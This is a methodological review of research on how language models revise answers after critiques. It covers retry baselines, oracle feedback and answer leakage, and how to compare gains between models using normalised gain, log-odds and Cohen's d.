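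A more serious discrepancy affects ARC-AGI1. Subtracting the gains from the final scores shows that the students started at 6.6 percent in the retry condition and at about 10 percent in the other two. These figures should match, because first attempts happen before the conditions differ. Nearly all of the gap comes from one student, Gemma 4 31B, which solved 10.5 percent of the puzzles on its first attempt in the retry condition and about 53 percent in the others. A difference that large on 400 puzzles can't be due to chance, so something in the set-up must have differed. Without this model, the three starting scores agree at a little over 6 percent. Excluding it also reduces self-feedback's lead over retrying from 8.7 points to about 5, and the best teacher's lead from 15 points to about 12.

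The design gives the critiques two other advantages. First, the teacher saw which tests the program had failed on Codeforces and how the submitted grid differed from the correct one on ARC-AGI1, while the student retrying alone apparently saw neither. A self-written comment on these tasks could pass on this information, which may account for part of the gain from self-feedback. Second, ten attempts with nine comments involve nearly twice as many model calls as ten attempts alone, and no condition used the extra calls for more attempts. No condition tested fresh attempts either, though these did much better than revision in İşcan's tests of small models. The gap between the retry column and the others is thus an upper estimate of how much critiques help at equal computation.

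### The baseline at different sizes

If retrying accounts for half or more of the gain, the next question is whether it accounts for the same amount in small and large models. The word-removal test could not have answered this. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) did include a revision without feedback in its work on summaries, but only with the 175-billion-parameter model. They gave the model a Reddit post and its first summary and asked for a better one, with or without a person's comments. One of the researchers judged that the revisions used a point from the comments 72 percent of the time when the model had seen them and 15 percent when it had not.

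This is good evidence that the largest model used the comments, but the gap exaggerates how well it used them. The 72 percent is for revisions that a program picked as the best of 20 by their similarity to the comments. The revisions without feedback were often exact copies of the first summary, so they could hardly have incorporated any of the comments.

Scheurer and colleagues also report that feedback helped most where the first summary was poor. When evaluators had ranked the first summary fourth of five, they preferred the revision with feedback 83 percent of the time, and when they had ranked it second, 7.8 percent. The researchers attribute this to a bad summary having more room for improvement. That may be so, but both summaries were ranked in the same comparison. A summary in fourth place has lost to three of the other four, and the revision was one of those four. This is again the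 problem of selecting on a bad result, and a second, independent ranking would have avoided it.

Saunders and colleagues trained models of five sizes to improve a summary both directly and with a critique that the model also wrote. Both kinds of revision clearly beat the original summary in the larger models, and neither had much effect in the smaller ones. This suggests that the small models lacked the ability to revise at all, regardless of how well they could understand a critique. Critiques improved on direct revision only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best was about as good for roughly the same computation, and keeping the best of eight direct revisions seemed to be better still.

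The per-student results of Cupiał and colleagues allow a similar comparison for recent models with outside critics. The table shows percentage-point gains on Omni-MATH for the two model families with the widest range of small sizes.

| Student | Retry | Best teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.4 | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 11.3 | 35.4 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.2 | 40.8 | 25.6 |
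| Qwen3.5, 2B | 16.4 | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 28.9 | 54.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 24.6 | 58.4 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 49.6 | 59.0 | 9.4 |

In the best-teacher column, larger models gain more, but they also gain more from retrying without a critique. The gain from retrying doubles from the smallest Llama model to the largest and triples in the Qwen family. Subtracting it shrinks the advantage of size and, for the largest Qwen model, reverses it. That model gained 49.6 points by retrying alone, so a critic had little left to add. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model in the study, solved 67.8 percent of the problems by retrying and 69.7 percent with its best teacher, while Llama 1B solved 11.1 percent by retrying and 28.3 percent with its best teacher.

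These differences don't show that small models are better at using feedback, because the teacher was chosen afterwards and the large models had less room to improve. But they are evidence against the idea that feedback does nothing for a model below some size, at least on this task. On the two puzzle tasks, Llama 1B solved none by retrying and no more than 2 percent with its best teacher. On Codeforces, it went from 1.8 percent with retrying to 21.3 percent with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher, which is a surprisingly large gain. The teacher's comments may have nearly spelled out the program. The researchers found that at most 5 percent of comments gave the solution away, but they checked only Omni-MATH and Linguini, and only with Gemma 4 26B as the student.

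## What does feedback written with knowledge of the answer isolate?

Comparing retries with and without a critique shows how much the critique added. If it added little, the model may have been unable to use a good critique, or the critique may have been bad, and the comparison doesn't show which. A critic barely better at the task than the model often can't tell what went wrong.

Researchers use oracle feedback, which comes from a critic who has the correct answer, the worked solution or the location of the error. They reason that if the critique is right and the model still fails, the fault lies with the model. Oracle feedback also makes it easier to compare models of different sizes, since the critic knows the answer however strong the model is. But blaming the model for the failure assumes that a critic who knows the answer writes a correct and usable comment, and that the model could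 have finished the problem once it accepted the comment.

### Three grades of help

Oracle feedback can reveal more or less of the answer. In the earlier shopping problem, a 15 percent discount applied to £240 of goods but not to the £12 delivery charge, and the model wrongly answered £214.20.

| What the critic reveals | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That the answer is wrong | "£214.20 is not correct." | Find the mistake, work out the right method and calculate |
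| Where the error is | "The mistake is in the step with the discount." | Work out the right method and calculate |
| How to fix it | "Take 15 percent off the goods only, then add delivery." | Calculate |

Two studies from 2023 are early examples of the first two grades. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues pointed out that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. That amounts to telling the model which of its answers are wrong. When Huang and colleagues withheld this signal, the models' accuracy fell after revision.

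*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues) used step-by-step solutions in which the first wrong step was known. Models were poor at finding that step themselves. When told where it was, they went back to that point, wrote a new step and continued from there, and accuracy rose. The correction was a kind of retry, however, since the model only learned where to start again.

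At the third grade, the critic may solve most of the problem. Cupiał and colleagues print an exchange about a coloured-grid puzzle in which the student had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross. The student had used mirror images for two of the arms. The teacher replied with the correct rotation for every arm, and the student then produced the right grid. The teacher had stated the whole rule without revealing the answer, so the student only had to apply it.

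### An almost ideal critic

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of oracle feedback. A "solver" model attempts a problem and, if its answer is wrong, receives feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Its prompt includes all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The solvers included Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking, all from late 2024 or early 2025.

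The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems (the 2024 AIME competition and MATH-500), two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, the harder MMLU Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and in base 16.

Jiang and colleagues compared three types of feedback. Binary feedback only told the solver that its answer was incorrect and asked for another. In the other two, a model received the correct answer, plus a worked solution where the test had one, and explained which steps were wrong or how to reach the right answer. That model was the solver itself in one condition and a separate, nominally stronger model in the other (GPT-4.1 mini in the printed examples). Because the instruction allowed either kind of explanation, the experiment doesn't separate the second and third grades of help.

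A program then replaced the final answer with the word "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback. For multiple-choice questions, it masked the letter of the correct option in all its usual forms. For factual questions, it masked every listed variant of the answer. For mathematics, it masked the answer wherever it stood alone as a number, which could damage a correct explanation. For example, if the answer is 2, the solver may read "divide both sides by [masked]".

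Accuracy rose over the rounds, then levelled off below what the researchers call target accuracy, the score a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The shortfall was 15 to 25 percentage points on AIME and 3 to 8 points on GPQA. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points and the shortfall there is about five to eight problems.

For the three Llama models, accuracy was generally higher with self-written explanations than with binary feedback, and higher still when the stronger model wrote the explanations. The first improvement shows that the solvers made some use of the explanations' content. Both critics knew the answer and had the same information and instructions, so the second improvement must come from how well they explained the error.

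The exchange ended at the first right answer, so accuracy could not fall, and the experiment did not test whether a model would give up a right answer under criticism.

### Repairing by elimination

On a multiple-choice question, knowing that an answer is wrong is valuable by itself. Suppose a model answers 40 percent of four-option questions correctly. On the rest, it picks at random from the three options it has not tried. One third of the 60 failures become right, so accuracy rises to 60 percent. A second guess brings it to 80 percent and a third to 100. With *k* options, first-try accuracy *a* and *j* further guesses, the result is

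a + (1 − a) × j/(k − 1).

The model can achieve this without knowing the subject, as long as it avoids repeating an answer. Any gain from binary feedback on such a test should be compared with this elimination baseline. With ten options, the maximum in MMLU Pro, one more guess would add less than 7 points to a starting score of 40, but ten attempts would still cover every option.

The solvers did worse than they would have by process of elimination. Jiang and colleagues grouped the questions by how often Llama 3.3 answered them correctly in 100 separate samples, and reported its first and final accuracy for each group. Their GPQA groups add up to 108 of 198 questions solved on the first attempt and 180 by the end. Llama 3.3 never chose the right option on the other 18, despite having ten attempts at four options and an explanation after every wrong answer. Guessing without repeating a rejected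 answer would have solved all 198 by the fourth attempt.

The most informative group is the questions that Llama 3.3 got right in at most a tenth of its samples, because they are the least likely to be solved by luck. The table's fifth column gives an upper limit on the share of questions that ten independent attempts could solve at the group's first-attempt accuracy. For example, an average chance of 5 percent per attempt gives at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and less if the chance varies between questions.

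| Task | Hardest questions | First attempt | After feedback | Ten independent attempts, at most | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% | 29% | 100% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% | 59% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% | 34% | Not possible |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% | 40% | Not possible |

The last two rows are good evidence of feedback use. A model can't find a product or the answer to a trivia question by elimination, and Llama 3.3 solved about twice as many of these problems as independent attempts could explain. The sorting is rough, though. On multiplication, the model had solved 26 problems in at least 90 percent of its samples but solved only 15 of them on its first attempt, so the samples and the first attempts probably used different settings.

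The first two rows suggest that the model often failed to abandon a rejected answer. This makes the small shortfall on GPQA better evidence of resistance than the large one on AIME. A solver that accepted only the verdict would have reached the right option on GPQA. On AIME, the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a solver could accept all the feedback and still be unable to finish the problem.

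Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop the solvers from repeating themselves. Raising the temperature (the randomness with which a model picks its next token) slightly in each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They then had Llama 4 Scout and Maverick generate 25 answers per round, deleted any the solver had already given, and chose at random from the rest. This helped on both multiple-choice and open questions, but the solvers still fell short of the target.

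That is surprising on a four-option test, because a method that always had a new answer to choose from would work by elimination and reach 100 percent. But when all 25 of a solver's answers repeated earlier ones, the procedure submitted one of those again, which probably explains at least some of the remaining failures on GPQA.

### Is the solver unwilling or unable?

Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini read Claude 3.7's attempts and classify the cause of each failure that remained after ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of these failures that o4-mini attributed to resistance, meaning that the solver did not follow the feedback, and to faulty feedback. The few others had causes such as ambiguous problems or answers in the wrong format.

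| Test | Resistance | Faulty feedback | Resistance, with extended thinking | Faulty feedback, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Two people labelled 50 randomly chosen errors per task, and o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is how models process feedback, not the quality of the feedback or the difficulty of the problems.

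The labels don't support the part about difficulty. "Did not follow the feedback" covers both a solver that ignores a comment and one that tries to follow it but gets the mathematics wrong. The instructions to o4-mini included a separate option for problems that were too complicated for the solver, but the published table has no column for it. Either o4-mini never chose this option, even for unsolved competition problems, or the researchers merged it with another category. The agreement with human labellers shows that people applied the definitions in the same way, but not that the definitions distinguish a solver that ignores feedback from one that lacks the ability to use it.

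Some of the percentages also rest on very few errors. For example, the GPQA figures for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, 85.7% and 14.3%, are what 6 and 1 out of 7 errors would give.

One of the printed examples shows how hard it is to separate a model's use of feedback from its general ability. The problem is to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2, because it assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The feedback explained that the region's boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the centre to the corners, and that these bisectors generally run at an angle. Scout restated this correctly and said that it had changed its approach. It then drew the bisectors, wrongly concluded that they enclosed a square, and arrived at 1/4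 again.

Jiang and colleagues present this as a gap between what a model says it will do and what it does. When they asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view, the solvers answered yes to each question more than 95 percent of the time. But Scout did try something new in its second attempt and failed at the geometry, so under the narrow definition of feedback use, this is a failure of base capability.

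The multiplication tasks could separate the two explanations better. In the base-10 version, the feedback explained how to split the problem into four smaller products, but the program hid their values so that the solver still had to calculate them. Because the base-16 calculation is harder, the researchers hid only the final sum in that version, and the solver just had to add up the partial products. If it still failed, it probably couldn't add reliably in base 16. Stubbornness would be an unlikely reason, since the solver had no belief to give up. Giving it the same sum as a new problem, without the failed attempt or the feedback, would show whether it can do the addition.

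A model can improve more on harder problems, however. Llama 4 Scout solved 2.2 percent of five-digit multiplications on its first attempt and 0.9 percent of six-digit ones, but it improved more on the six-digit problems after feedback.

The three Llama models also tended to fail on different problems. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, all three failed on only 2. For five-digit multiplication, all three failed on 1 of 141. We would expect more overlap if the remaining errors were just the hardest problems or questions with a wrong answer key. AIME had the most overlap, with 5 of 14. This fits the idea that failures on AIME are due more to the difficulty of the problems, and failures elsewhere more to the individual models.

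Jiang and colleagues emphasise confidence as the explanation. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how widely these varied (semantic entropy). The solver corrected almost none of its errors when the answers nearly all agreed, and 40 to 80 percent when they varied widely. But they took the samples after showing the solver its earlier answer and the feedback, so the measure partly contains the outcome it is supposed to predict. A solver that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback has already failed to correct its error. A second measure, based on the probabilities that Llama 4 Scout assigned to the words of its answer, predicted first-try accuracy well but improvement poorly. Varied answers would also help a solver that ignored the feedback, because another try would be more likely to be right.

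### When the critic has the answer and is still wrong

The argument for oracle feedback depends on the critique being correct, but the table of error labels shows that it often isn't. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, o4-mini attributed a quarter to nearly a third of the remaining errors to faulty feedback, even though the critic knew the answer.

A law question in the appendix of the same study shows how this happens. A homeowner misses two insurance payments, her house burns down, and the question asks for her best argument for recovering the loss. The solver chose the lack of a cancellation notice. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, knew which option was right but not why. It correctly told the solver to look at the structure of the contract, but then argued that the insurer's duty to pay usually depends on the homeowner's payments. The accepted answer is that the insurer's duty was independent of her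 payments, so the feedback led the solver away from it.

The answer key may also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues illustrate resistance with a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. Scout chose wheat, citing the work of Norman Borlaug, and chose it again after feedback that a different cereal came first. But the standard account begins with Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico, so Scout was probably right to resist. The score counts this as a failure to use feedback, and a model that yields to any correction would do better on the test.

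Klissarov and colleagues give a subtler example, a conversation in which Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its answer to a differential equation twice despite what they call precise mathematical corrections from a teacher with access to the solution. Flash had answered that the solution shrinks towards zero like −1/z as z grows, but the accepted answer tends to 1. The teacher's first hint usefully questioned the assumption that the solution becomes small, and Flash rejected it. The second hint told Flash to add a term that would cancel a leftover proportional to 1/z³. This would have refined the wrong answer without changing its main term, so Flash would still have been wrong if it had followed the hint. Flash's behaviour was still poor (it stopped reasoning altogether before its last reply), but only the first hint tested whether it could use a good critique.

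Even a fixed template can contain mistakes. The sample solution that Jiang and colleagues print for five-digit multiplication lists four correct partial products of 19,365 × 12,534 but gives their total as 242,579,910 instead of 242,720,910. If the error is only in the printed example, it did no harm, but a critic working from a wrong total would reject right answers.

### When the critique gives the answer away

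A critic that knows the answer may reveal it, and a student that copies it will appear to use feedback very well. Masking the exact answer doesn't remove descriptions that fit only that answer. For example, "Think of the capital of France" passes a filter for the word "Paris". Such hints may help explain why Llama 3.3 eventually solved three quarters of the trivia questions it almost never got right on its own.

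Klissarov and colleagues told the teacher not to reveal the answer, then checked its messages, first by searching for the answer as text and then by asking another model whether the message gave the solution away. These checks flagged 0.3 percent of cases on average. The teachers were Gemini and GPT models, which follow such an instruction well. Cupiał and colleagues used a judge model to check comments from thirteen teachers, some very small, and found leaks in no more than 5 percent. Teachers without the answer leaked least, and the differences were mostly among smaller teachers.

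Both figures look small, but they are rates per comment, and a student that keeps failing receives many comments. If each comment has a 0.3 percent chance of giving the answer away, the chance of at least one leak in nine comments is about 2.7 percent. At 5 percent per comment, it is 37 percent. This assumes that leaks are independent, and 5 percent was the highest rate the audit found, so the real figure for most pairs of models is probably much lower. Still, a student that fails nine times and is then told the answer will usually get it right, and the result will count as a successful repair. An audit should therefore report how many of the repaired problems had a comment that gave the answer away.

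The amount of leakage also matters for deciding how much a teacher's knowledge is worth.

### What the answer adds to a critic's comments

In most of the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the teacher did not have the answer. In a smaller set, they varied what the teacher knew, using the four Gemma 4 models, each as student and teacher. The score in the table is the percentage of problems solved by each attempt, averaged over the ten attempts, so solving a problem earlier raises the score.

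| Task | Without the answer | With extra information | What the teacher received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini | 15.1 | 33.1 | Final answer |
| Omni-MATH | 42.8 | 47.5 | Final answer |
| Omni-MATH | 42.8 | 47.1 | Full worked solution |
| ARC-AGI1 | 30.3 | 32.8 | Final answer |
| Codeforces | 54.7 | 55.6 | Working program |

When the teacher was given the answer, the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5 to 46.3 percent on Linguini, the puzzles about unfamiliar languages, and from 36.2 to 40.8 percent on ARC-AGI1. Cupiał and colleagues attribute the differences between benchmarks to what the teacher already knew. On Codeforces, the teacher saw the results of running the student's program, including details of the first failed test. This was already a form of oracle feedback, so the correct program added almost nothing. On Linguini, the teachers could rarely solve the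 puzzles themselves, so they had little to go on without the answer.

The Linguini result is a good argument for an oracle control. Without one, we would conclude that the Gemma students could barely learn from comments about these puzzles, when much of the problem was that the teachers' comments weren't useful. The result also limits what we can conclude about the weakest models in the main experiment. Llama 1B solved at most 2 percent of the Linguini puzzles with its best teacher, but that teacher didn't have the answers. Only Gemma teachers working with Gemma students had them, so we don't know how Llama 1B would have done with a teacher that did.

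However, leakage could account for much of the Linguini gain. Suppose every comment had a 5 percent chance of revealing the answer and the student always used it. The student would then solve 37 percent of the problems it would otherwise have missed, raising the score from 19.5 to about 49 percent, slightly more than the observed 46.3. At 1 percent per comment, leakage would add only about 7 points. The audit did cover Linguini, but its limit of "no more than 5 percent" is too loose to distinguish between these cases.

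More than half of the Linguini puzzles remained unsolved even when the teacher had the answer. The teacher received only the final answer, such as a translated phrase, and had to work out the underlying language rule itself to write a useful comment, so these failures don't show that the students couldn't use good feedback. On Omni-MATH, giving the teachers the full solution helped no more than giving them the final answer. Either the teachers could reconstruct the rest of the argument, or the students couldn't use the extra detail.

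### What this leaves open about size

An oracle control gives every student a critic that knows the answer. Its main effect is to stop differences in the critic's knowledge from favouring weaker or stronger students. The quality of the explanation can still vary, because the critic writes a new comment for each mistake and may understand some mistakes better than others. The student's result also still depends on whether it understands the comment, is willing to drop its answer, and can carry out the correction. All three may improve with model size, so a small model that fails after oracle feedback could be lacking any of them.

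A stricter design would give every model the same wrong answer with the same correct comment, as in the word-removal test. This would remove differences in the critic's explanations and in the mix of errors, though a model may treat someone else's answer differently from its own.

Jiang and colleagues tested only large solvers, so their results can't show whether oracle feedback stops working below some size. Klissarov and colleagues compared models of several sizes, using a teacher that had the solution. The larger Gemini 2.5 models tended to do better than the smaller ones on four sets of hard problems, and Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the ability to incorporate feedback grows with size. However, they measured the share of problems solved up to each turn, which includes first-try successes, so the larger models' final lead may be no greater than their lead after the first try.

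## How can gains be compared between models that start from different scores?

Final accuracy favours the model that starts higher, and raw gain favours the one that starts lower, so neither shows which of two unequal models makes better use of a critique. The usual remedy is to divide the gain by the headroom, the distance between the starting score and a perfect score. This gives the normalised gain:

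normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

A model that goes from 20 to 44 percent and one that goes from 80 to 86 percent both have a normalised gain of 0.3, because each covered 30 percent of the distance to full marks.

### A measure from physics teaching

Physics teachers made the formula popular. In *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), Hake collected test results from before and after 62 introductory mechanics courses with a total of 6,542 students. To compare classes whose starting averages ranged from 18 to 71 percent, Hake divided each class's average gain by the largest gain it could have made. The 14 lecture-based courses averaged 0.23, and the 48 that had students discuss and work through problems in class averaged 0.48.

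Hake defended normalised gain by pointing out that it was almost uncorrelated with the starting score. Across the 62 courses, starting scores had a correlation of +0.55 with final scores, −0.49 with raw gains and +0.02 with normalised gains. Normalised gain became the usual measure in physics teaching. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide to tests of this kind, notes that social scientists outside physics more often report an effect size, which is the raw gain divided by the spread of the students' scores.

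The main criticism of normalised gain is that it corrects too much for starting score. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, studied 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that it is biased in favour of groups that start high. An earlier preprint, *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), explains why. Dividing by the headroom assumes that points are harder to gain the higher a group starts. A ten-point gain therefore counts as 0.5 for a group that starts at 80 percent and 0.125 for one that starts at 20 percent. If points near the top are only a little harder to gain, the correction is much too large. The preprint favours Cohen's *d*, the raw gain divided by the pooled standard deviation. Because scores bunch together near the ceiling, *d* also gives extra credit for gains there, but less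 than normalised gain does.

Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, replied that the critics had left out differences in general ability between groups of students, which may affect how they respond to the same teaching. If more able students both start higher and learn a larger share of what they don't yet know, their higher normalised gains reflect real learning, not a flaw in the formula. Coletta and Steinert recommend interpreting the gains alongside a separate measure of ability, such as a test of scientific reasoning.

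The same disagreement arises with language models. If strong models have higher normalised gains, the formula may favour them, or they may be better at using critiques, and the before-and-after scores alone can't show which. Hake's defence, that normalised gain has almost no correlation with starting score, supports the formula only if classes that start higher really learn no better. We can't assume the same of language models, because whether stronger models use feedback better is the question in dispute.

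### What the formula assumes

Splitting the gain into repairs and harm, as before, and dividing by the headroom gives

normalised gain = r − h × a/(1 − a),

where *r* is the repair rate, *h* the harm rate and *a* the starting score. If revision never spoils a right answer, the normalised gain is simply the repair rate. Otherwise it is lower, and the penalty grows with the starting score. At 50 percent, each point of harm costs one point of normalised gain. At 91 percent it costs ten, and at 98 percent it costs 49.

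In the hinting tests by Hou and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus started at 91.0 percent. With hints, it corrected 39 of its 103 errors but lost 32 of its 1,042 correct answers, so its repair rate was 38 percent but its normalised gain was only 7 percent. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku lost a larger share of its correct answers (6 percent against 3), but it started at 78 percent, so these losses were smaller relative to its number of errors, and its normalised gain was 28 percent.

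The formula also assumes that all remaining errors are equally easy to repair. This is unlikely for language models, since a stronger model has usually already solved the easy problems. Some errors can't be repaired at all. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities*, which covers predictors that lose some of their input data, such as sensor readings, and can't be retrained. A correction can remove such a predictor's bias but not the ambiguity in the remaining data. In their controlled experiments, the improvement tracked the correctable error rather than the total error.

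Mistakes in a test's answer key lower normalised gain more for language models that start with higher scores. Suppose the key is wrong for three of 100 problems. After good critiques, a small model goes from 40 to 97 right and a large one from 94 to 97. Both have corrected everything that a truthful critique could correct, but the normalised gain is 95 percent for the small model and 50 percent for the large one.

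### Points, shares and odds

Which measure of gain stays constant across models depends on how a critique changes their scores. If a critique adds a fixed number of points, raw gain is the same for all models. If it repairs a fixed share of the errors, normalised gain is the same. If it multiplies the odds of success (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by a fixed factor, the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, is the same.

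Log-odds are symmetric around 50 percent, so a gain from 2 to 4 percent counts the same as a gain from 96 to 98 percent. Researchers in many fields use them for percentages because adding a fixed amount to the log-odds never takes a score below 0 or above 100 percent.

The choice between shares and odds can decide which model looks better. If a critique triples the odds, a model at 20 percent rises to 43 and a model at 80 percent rises to 92. Their log-odds gains are equal, but their normalised gains are 29 and 62 percent. If the critique multiplies the odds by *k*,

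normalised gain = (k − 1)a / (1 + (k − 1)a),

which always rises with the starting score when *k* is above 1. The reverse happens if the critique repairs 30 percent of every model's errors. The normalised gains are then equal, but the model that starts at 20 percent gains 1.15 in log-odds and the one that starts at 80 percent gains 0.43. A researcher who picks a measure has therefore already assumed something about how critiques work.

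Cohen's *d* is a fourth option. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the accuracy, so *d* is calculated from the same two percentages.

### Trouble near a perfect score

Normalised gain becomes unstable when the starting score is close to 100 percent. On a test of 500 problems, a model that starts at 98 percent has ten errors, so one more correction raises its normalised gain by 10 points. For a model that starts at 50 percent, one more correction adds 0.4 points. A two-point drop in score also has a larger effect at a high starting score. Falling from 98 to 96 percent gives a normalised gain of −100 percent, while falling from 20 to 18 percent gives −2.5 percent.

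Ratios of this kind cause the same trouble elsewhere. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) test methods for making a model forget some of its training data. They measure how far a method moves the model towards one that never saw the data, and divide this by the original distance between the two models. They report absolute gains beside the ratio, and do not treat the ratio as a stable effect size when the original distance is negligible. Studies of feedback could likewise report the starting score, the final score and the number of errors.

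Normalised gains can also be averaged in more than one way. Hake's definition uses the ratio of class averages, but many researchers calculate a ratio for each student and average those. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, reports that the two results hardly differ for large classes but may differ quite a bit for small ones. For language models, the equivalent of a student is usually a test or a category of problem. If a model falls from 90 to 80 percent on one test and rises from 20 to 60 percent on another of equal size, its normalised gains are −100 and +50 percent, which average −25 percent. Averaging the scores first gives a rise from 55 to 70 percent, a normalised gain of +33 percent.

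The ratio of averages is steadier because it weights each test by the number of errors left on it, here one to eight. But those weights differ between models, because a strong model's errors are concentrated on the hard tests while a weak model's are spread over all of them. Two models with identical normalised gains on every test can therefore have different overall figures. Averaging normalised gains over individual problems is impossible when a model answers each problem once, because a problem it got right has no headroom to divide by.

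### Two models, one set of corrupted answers

A recent experiment shows how much the comparison depends on the measure. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a large and a small model revise the same flawed answers, with and without a comment. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult user requests, mostly about code and mathematics. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four flawed versions of each answer, each with one error, for a total of 2,000 drafts. Each error either swapped cause and effect, removed an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database loses its condition and deletes every account.

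Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments on each draft in the style of a hurried user. One gave a way to fix the error, one described what was wrong, and one stated only that the answer was wrong. Two models revised the drafts, Gemini 3 Flash as the large model and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the small one. In the retry baseline, each model received no comment and was only asked to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision fixed the planted error.

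The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had objected to an answer of their own accord. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved with and without the comment, then four measures of the difference calculated from these percentages. For the planted errors, the table uses the comment that says how to fix the error.

| Data and model | Without comment | With comment | Raw gain | Normalised gain | Log-odds gain | Cohen's *d* |
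|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large | 86.3 | 95.6 | 9.3 | 68% | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Planted errors, small | 42.7 | 77.9 | 35.2 | 61% | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| Real conversations, large | 70 | 89 | 19 | 63% | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| Real conversations, small | 26 | 53 | 27 | 36% | 1.17 | 0.57 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the small model benefits far more from feedback. Raw gain and Cohen's *d* both support this on both kinds of data. By normalised gain, the large model benefits more on both, narrowly on planted errors and by a wide margin in real conversations. By log-odds, the gaps are small, with the small model ahead by 0.31 on planted errors and the large one ahead by 0.08 in real conversations. If every revision is treated as independent, the standard error of each gap is about 0.15, so the first gap is about two standard errors and the second could easily be chance. On the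 odds scale, there is little sign that either model uses comments better.

The small model's figures on planted errors are uncertain. The study's text gives 42.7 and 77.9 percent, but its tables give 49.2 and 80.8. The tables' figures are probably right, because they are the averages of the four error types. Using them changes the small model's normalised gain only to 62 percent and its log-odds gain to 1.47, and the two models stay in the same order. The researchers also count 574 drafts that the small model fixed only when given a comment, but a gain of 31.6 points on 2,000 drafts requires at least 632. The small model's percentages must therefore be based on no more than about 1,800 revisions, and the study doesn't explain what happened to the rest.

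Changing the data can also reverse the log-odds result. When the 250 creative writing requests left out of the main analysis are included, the large model goes from 77.1 to 96.9 percent and the small one from 40.4 to 76.7. The large model then has the larger gain in log-odds, 2.23 against 1.58, though its raw gain is still smaller. But when people checked the corrupted creative answers, 41 percent were not wrong, compared with under 2 percent of the others. There is no reason for a model to undo a harmless change unless a comment asks for it, so these drafts inflate the apparent effect of comments, most of all for a model that follows instructions closely.

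With weaker comments, the small model again had the larger raw gain and the large model the larger normalised gain. When told only what was wrong, the small model gained about 17 points and the large one 6.5, which are normalised gains of 33 and 47 percent. When told only that the answer was wrong, they gained 10 and 3 points, or 20 and 25 percent normalised. These figures compare results on 400 drafts with the baseline for all 2,000, and the large model's baseline on the 400 alone was a few points lower. On the drafts among those 400 that swapped cause and effect, the large model resolved 79.6 percent when told only that the answer was wrong, compared with 84.8 percent when given no comment.

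### What the comparison can't settle

The two models come from different companies, which trained them on different data with different methods, so we can't attribute any difference in feedback use to scale. The large model also had an advantage because it had planted the errors and written the comments itself. It may recognise its own style of error, which would raise its score without comments, or understand its own style of comment, which would raise its score with them.

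The judge is also less reliable on real conversations. Its verdicts agreed well with people's on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but on real conversations kappa was 0.24. Comments in real conversations don't always give the right answer, and without it a model has to guess what the user will object to. The judge also scored whether the revision addressed the complaint, not whether the answer was right.

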